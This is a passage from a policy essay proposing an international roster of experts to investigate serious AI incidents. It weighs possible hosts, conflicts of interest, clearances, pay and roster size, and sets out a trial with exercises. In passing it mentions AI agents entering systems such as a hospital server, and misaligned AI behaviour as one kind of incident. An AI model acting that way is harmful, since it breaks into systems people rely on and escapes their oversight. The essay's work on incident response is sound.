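But the network works on measurement. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and marked the completion of their first guidance document. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the guidance covers how to choose tests, get a model to perform at its best and keep suitable logs. These skills would help responders reproduce an AI system's behaviour. The institute's account doesn't mention any role in incidents, and the members plan to work next on testing AI agents. Governments would have to add incident work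 to the network's remit soon after narrowing it.

Members also have national interests. The US institute, CAISI, will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). Other institutes presumably do the same for their own countries. An affected state might wonder whether an American official would press an American developer hard for its records.

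The Just Security proposal would include China in the network because AI harms spread regardless of alliances. The Chatham House proposal, by Wilkinson and colleagues, would instead build on groups such as the Five Eyes, whose members already share intelligence. Those members would be reluctant to show Chinese officials a weakness in their power grids or an American company's most advanced model.

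The network could deal with this by sharing alerts with a wide group of states and letting each affected state choose its responders from a shorter list. China might join the alert group, since Washington has already proposed an incident line to Beijing for cases that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). A joint team would require much more trust than sharing alerts.

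### A UN office

A roster hosted by the UN could serve every member state, including the many without an AI institute. Its experts could also have the legal immunities of people on UN missions, which would otherwise take years to negotiate. The UN disarmament office already keeps a roster of several hundred weapons experts without employing them.

The most likely candidate is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), set up in 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that ODET could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty, but they don't propose that it run response teams.

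ODET is mainly a policy office, with no large technical staff and no established access to developers' systems, so it would have to rely on others for almost everything except legitimacy. Wilkinson and colleagues think multilateral forums deliberate too slowly for an emergency. A UN mandate also doesn't guarantee quick access. In 2013, a UN team with a valid mandate and qualified experts waited months for permission to enter Syria.

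ODET could do a smaller job well without technical knowledge of AI models. It could publish a standard request form and template terms, and pass requests from countries with no allies on the roster to whoever runs it.

### National cyber teams and FIRST

A country that suffers an AI incident will probably call its national cyber response team first. These teams know the local networks, and many answer calls day and night. They also have an association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990. Its hundreds of members include government, company and university teams.

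FIRST helps these teams find and trust one another. It also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share a message. An AI roster could adopt these labels immediately. But FIRST doesn't send teams to emergencies, and it would need new staff and money to start doing so.

FIRST also has less political freedom than its membership suggests. It is incorporated in the United States, and it suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls. It suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Any non-profit host would face similar pressure, so its founders should choose carefully where to incorporate it.

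The greater difficulty is expertise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says existing response practice covers some AI incidents, such as data leaks, but largely excludes stolen models and misaligned behaviour. A good cybersecurity team could find out how an AI agent entered a hospital's server, but might not know how to test whether it would do so again.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released models, recommends that cyber, biosecurity and national security agencies create their own AI response teams and link them through joint drills. It puts domestic capacity first, which is sensible for countries that can afford it, and a visiting team needs a competent local counterpart anyway. But if every country had to build its own team before getting outside help, the countries that most need a roster would have to wait the longest for help.

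### An independent non-profit

METR's investigation at OpenAI is the best evidence for a non-profit roster, because three people from two small organisations produced important findings within a month. A non-profit can hire quickly and pay more than most governments. Two rival governments might also find a non-profit easier to accept than each other's officials.

A non-profit couldn't give its experts diplomatic immunity or require anyone to open records. It would depend on developers' invitations and on donors, some of whom may own shares in AI companies. METR has already chosen some of its wording with future invitations in mind, and a host that arranged many investigations would have even more to lose by offending a large developer.

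Governments could reduce this dependence by paying the non-profit for several years in advance and signing the access terms themselves. They would have to do this before the first serious disagreement with a developer, because a non-profit that is short of money could hardly risk a dispute.

### No new body

Case-by-case help has already worked. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists, OpenAI invited METR, and Costa Rica got help from three governments and Microsoft. Another option is to strengthen likely victims directly. More than 100 organisations have called for AI developers and governments to give funding, tools, access to models and practical support to under-resourced operators of critical infrastructure, according to CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense*. This support could prevent some incidents, which is better than investigating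 them afterwards.

It also avoids creating an office that could have little to do. Nobody knows how many countries would request an AI team in a year, and there could be only two.

However, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives a good reason for acting early. It finds that other fields' approaches to emergencies share three features: commitments to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and a regular place to meet. These fields built trust over decades, often after disasters. The paper argues that AI governance has to develop the same capacity before its first disaster, without knowing what form that disaster will take.

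Case-by-case help also favours countries that have powerful friends, as Costa Rica did, or enough of a developer's customers to get its attention.

A full-scale international office seems premature, but some shared preparation is worth paying for now. In the most practical arrangement, national cyber teams would receive requests, the institutes' network would keep the list and the agreements with developers, and non-profits would supply some of the investigators. If countries outside the network didn't trust it, the list could later move to an independent secretariat.

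### Where the experts work

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who could investigate a serious AI incident. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful account of where they work. It examines how the US government could bring in outside experts during a crisis, and draws on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and non-profits. Even the government had no complete database of its own cleared AI security specialists, and companies were reluctant to describe their staff.

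The study covers only the United States and focuses on its citizens, but it gives an idea of the imbalance. The leading AI companies employed hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. CAISI, which one interviewee considered the government's leading group for assessing AI, had just over 20 staff. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI corps in 2024, but a number of them soon left.

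Not all of those hundreds are suitable. A researcher may be excellent at training models to refuse dangerous requests but have no experience preserving evidence. O'Brien and colleagues found that people with world-class expertise in both AI and a second field, such as cybersecurity or biology, were extremely rare. A team can combine specialists, but it needs someone who can translate between them, and they warn that a shared technical language usually takes longer to develop than a crisis lasts. Joint exercises would therefore be at least as useful as adding more people to the roster.

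### Conflicts of interest

A roster that bars developers' employees from investigating their own company or a competitor loses most of the people who know advanced models best. It should accept that loss for any work that involves a developer's confidential records. An OpenAI engineer who examined Anthropic's logs could learn trade secrets without meaning to, and Anthropic would probably refuse access.

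Developers' staff can still help in other ways. Engineers from the company involved can explain its systems as witnesses. Those from other companies can train responders, build analysis tools or help with incidents involving openly released models. The investigators would have to come mainly from institutes, universities, non-profits and security companies.

These people can have conflicts of interest too. Someone who left a developer last year may still own valuable shares in it. A university laboratory may depend on a company's grants, and a non-profit may rely on free access to its models. Under US rules, financial interests can keep people out of government work, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that many would sell their shares for an appointment of a few weeks.

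The roster could ask its members to declare shares, grants, job offers and recent employers every year, and again before each mission. Anyone with a financial interest in the developer or a close competitor would be ineligible to investigate. For weaker links, such as an old research grant, the affected state could see the declaration and decide whether to accept the person, since strict rules on every link might leave nobody qualified.

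### Clearances and pay

Requiring security clearances for all of a roster's work would slow it down. In the United States, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Only citizens can get them, and most of the country's AI specialists with doctorates were born abroad.

Most of the work on a case like the Medicare breach wouldn't require secret information. The roster could keep such work unclassified and ask each state to supply its own cleared staff for work on military or intelligence networks. Foreign specialists in the United States who can't join US classified work might then be available to help other countries, if export rules allow it.

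Pay is a bigger obstacle. GOARN relies on employers to keep paying their experts, and an AI institute or university could do the same. But self-employed experts have no employer to pay them, and a developer shouldn't pay people who are investigating it.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, the US government could pay an outside expert or consultant a base rate of about US$163,000 a year in 2025, while top researchers at AI companies could earn millions. Someone who earns US$1 million a year would give up about US$48,000 by joining a three-week mission at the government's rate. Some people would do this once out of public spirit, but a roster's organizers can't count on them doing it every year.

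Retainers would help by getting slow paperwork done before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues describe "zero-hour" arrangements, in which the government hires and clears people in advance but calls on them only when needed. They also favour a national reserve corps with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists, so that members wouldn't risk their jobs by answering a call.

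### Release during a shared crisis

Retainers and job protection work less well when every employer needs its own staff. O'Brien and colleagues expect organisations to resist lending experts in a crisis that makes them valuable at home. GOARN had this problem during COVID-19, and it could develop faster in an AI incident. If a flaw in a widely used AI agent affected banks in 30 countries on the same morning, each institute's government would want its specialists at home within hours.

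National reserves would compete with an international roster for the same people. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a permanent American reserve, set up by law, of AI experts who already hold security clearances (ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*). Someone on both lists would almost certainly serve the United States first. The international roster should therefore ask its members which other lists they are on, and not count those on a national reserve as available in a crisis that also affects that country.

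A few posts should be exempt from recall. The roster could pay institutes to employ a total of six extra specialists, enough for one team, on the written condition that no government can withdraw them during a mission. An institute's minister would find this hard to accept, but it would be easier if the extra salaries came from a common fund.

However, a shared crisis may need fewer people if the roster combines countries' requests, which could do more to ease a shortage of experts than recruiting. Suppose one developer's agents have entered systems in ten countries. Ten separate teams of six would take 60 people, all asking for the same records. One team of six at the developer and one liaison officer for each country would take only 16.

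### How large a roster would have to be

If the roster sent 12 missions a year, each with six people for 21 days, it would need 1,512 person-days (12 × 6 × 21), or about four people in the field on an average day. GOARN's average is about 13.

The average is a poor guide to how many experts to list. Three simultaneous missions would require 18 people. If only one listed expert in five is free, the roster must list 18 ÷ 0.2 = 90 experts. All these inputs are assumptions, and the table shows the effect of changing one at a time.

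| Assumption changed | Average number in the field | Experts to list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 90 |
| Missions last 42 days | 8 | 90 |
| Six missions happen at once | 4 | 180 |
| One expert in ten is free | 4 | 180 |
| One expert in two is free | 4 | 36 |

Availability has the greatest effect on how long the list must be. For example, one in five listed experts would be available if employers released half of them, half of those had the right skills for the case, and four fifths of the remainder had no conflict of interest (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2). If the mission also required a clearance that only half of the remaining experts held, the figure would fall to one in ten and the list would have to double. A manager who persuades employers to release more people, or avoids unnecessary clearances, can therefore add as many available experts as a large recruitment drive.

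The allowance for three missions at once is generous if incidents are unrelated. With 12 missions a year starting at random times, more than three would be under way at once on only about two days a year. Longer missions would overlap more often, so the second row of the table is a little optimistic. But the calculation fails if incidents share a cause, as several incidents involving OpenAI's agents seem to have.

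Ninety experts would mean nine from each of the network's ten members. Nine people would be over 40% of CAISI's staff at its 2025 size. Some institutes are larger, but the network couldn't comfortably fill the list without universities, non-profits and security companies.

Salaries would be affordable. At US$500,000 per expert per year, the experts' time on missions would cost about US$2.1 million a year. Computing could cost more, about US$4.8 million if every mission used as much model access as METR did at OpenAI. Answering the phone around the clock would be another large expense, because one post takes about five full-time employees, more than the average number of experts on missions at any one time. Institutes in different time zones could share the shifts, or existing cyber teams could take the first call and wake an AI specialist if necessary.

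### A one-year trial

Existing bodies could test most of these assumptions in a year without a treaty. Britain's AISI already coordinates the institutes' network, so it could keep the list of experts. Three other institutes and their national cyber teams could join, along with a non-profit such as METR and two developers that agree to the access terms in advance. Thirty experts would be enough for the test, since about six would be free at any time under the assumption above.

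One participating country should be outside the network and have little AI expertise. Otherwise, organisers might show only that well-prepared governments can help one another. The study *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates governments' readiness on whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI, have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and have experience of real incidents. Organisers could use these criteria to find a country that meets none of them.

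The organisers would call four exercises without warning. For each, the developer would prepare realistic records, and the organisers would hide several facts in them, such as a second affected country, a missing set of transcripts or a falsified log entry. The country's own staff would work alone for two days and submit their findings. A visiting team of six would then join them for five days, with some members in person and others remote. The organisers could count what the team found that local staff had missed. Some of the difference would come from the extra time, so in one exercise the local staff should continue alone for the full week.

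Two of the exercises should start on the same day, with a scenario in which the institutes' own countries are also under attack. This would test whether employers release people when they have a reason to refuse. Visiting teams would join three of the four exercises, using 90 person-days of experts' time (3 × 6 × 5).

The trial should also accept real requests, though it may receive none. The organisers would judge the exercises and any real missions by four measures. The targets in the table are suggestions.

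| Measure | How to count it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first contact | From the request to a conversation with a suitable specialist | One hour |
| Time to access | From the request to the first developer records the team can search | Three days |
| Requests refused | Every request that gets no team, with the reason and who refused | At most one in five |
| Findings acted on | Share of recommendations that the country or developer carries out within 90 days | At least half |

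Time to access should run until investigators can search the records, because a developer can promise cooperation within an hour and then take two weeks to arrange access. The log of refusals should distinguish between employers that wouldn't release staff, developers that wouldn't open records, and governments that wouldn't admit a particular expert. It should also include requests that the host informally discouraged, or the refusal rate will look lower than it is.

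The last measure is the easiest to distort, since a team can raise its score by recommending things the country was already going to do. An outside reviewer should check whether each recommendation was new and whether anyone carried it out. In an exercise, the reviewer could return after 90 days to see whether the country had, for example, started keeping the logs the team found missing.

The trial could show which step fails first, though four exercises would be too few to show that a roster reduces harm. If experts arrive within a day but developers take three weeks to open their records, governments should work on access and leave the list at 30. If developers open their records promptly but employers won't release anyone, the money should go on retainers and cover for absent staff. If participating countries have real incidents during the year but don't call on the roster, the organisers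 should ask them why before recruiting anyone else.
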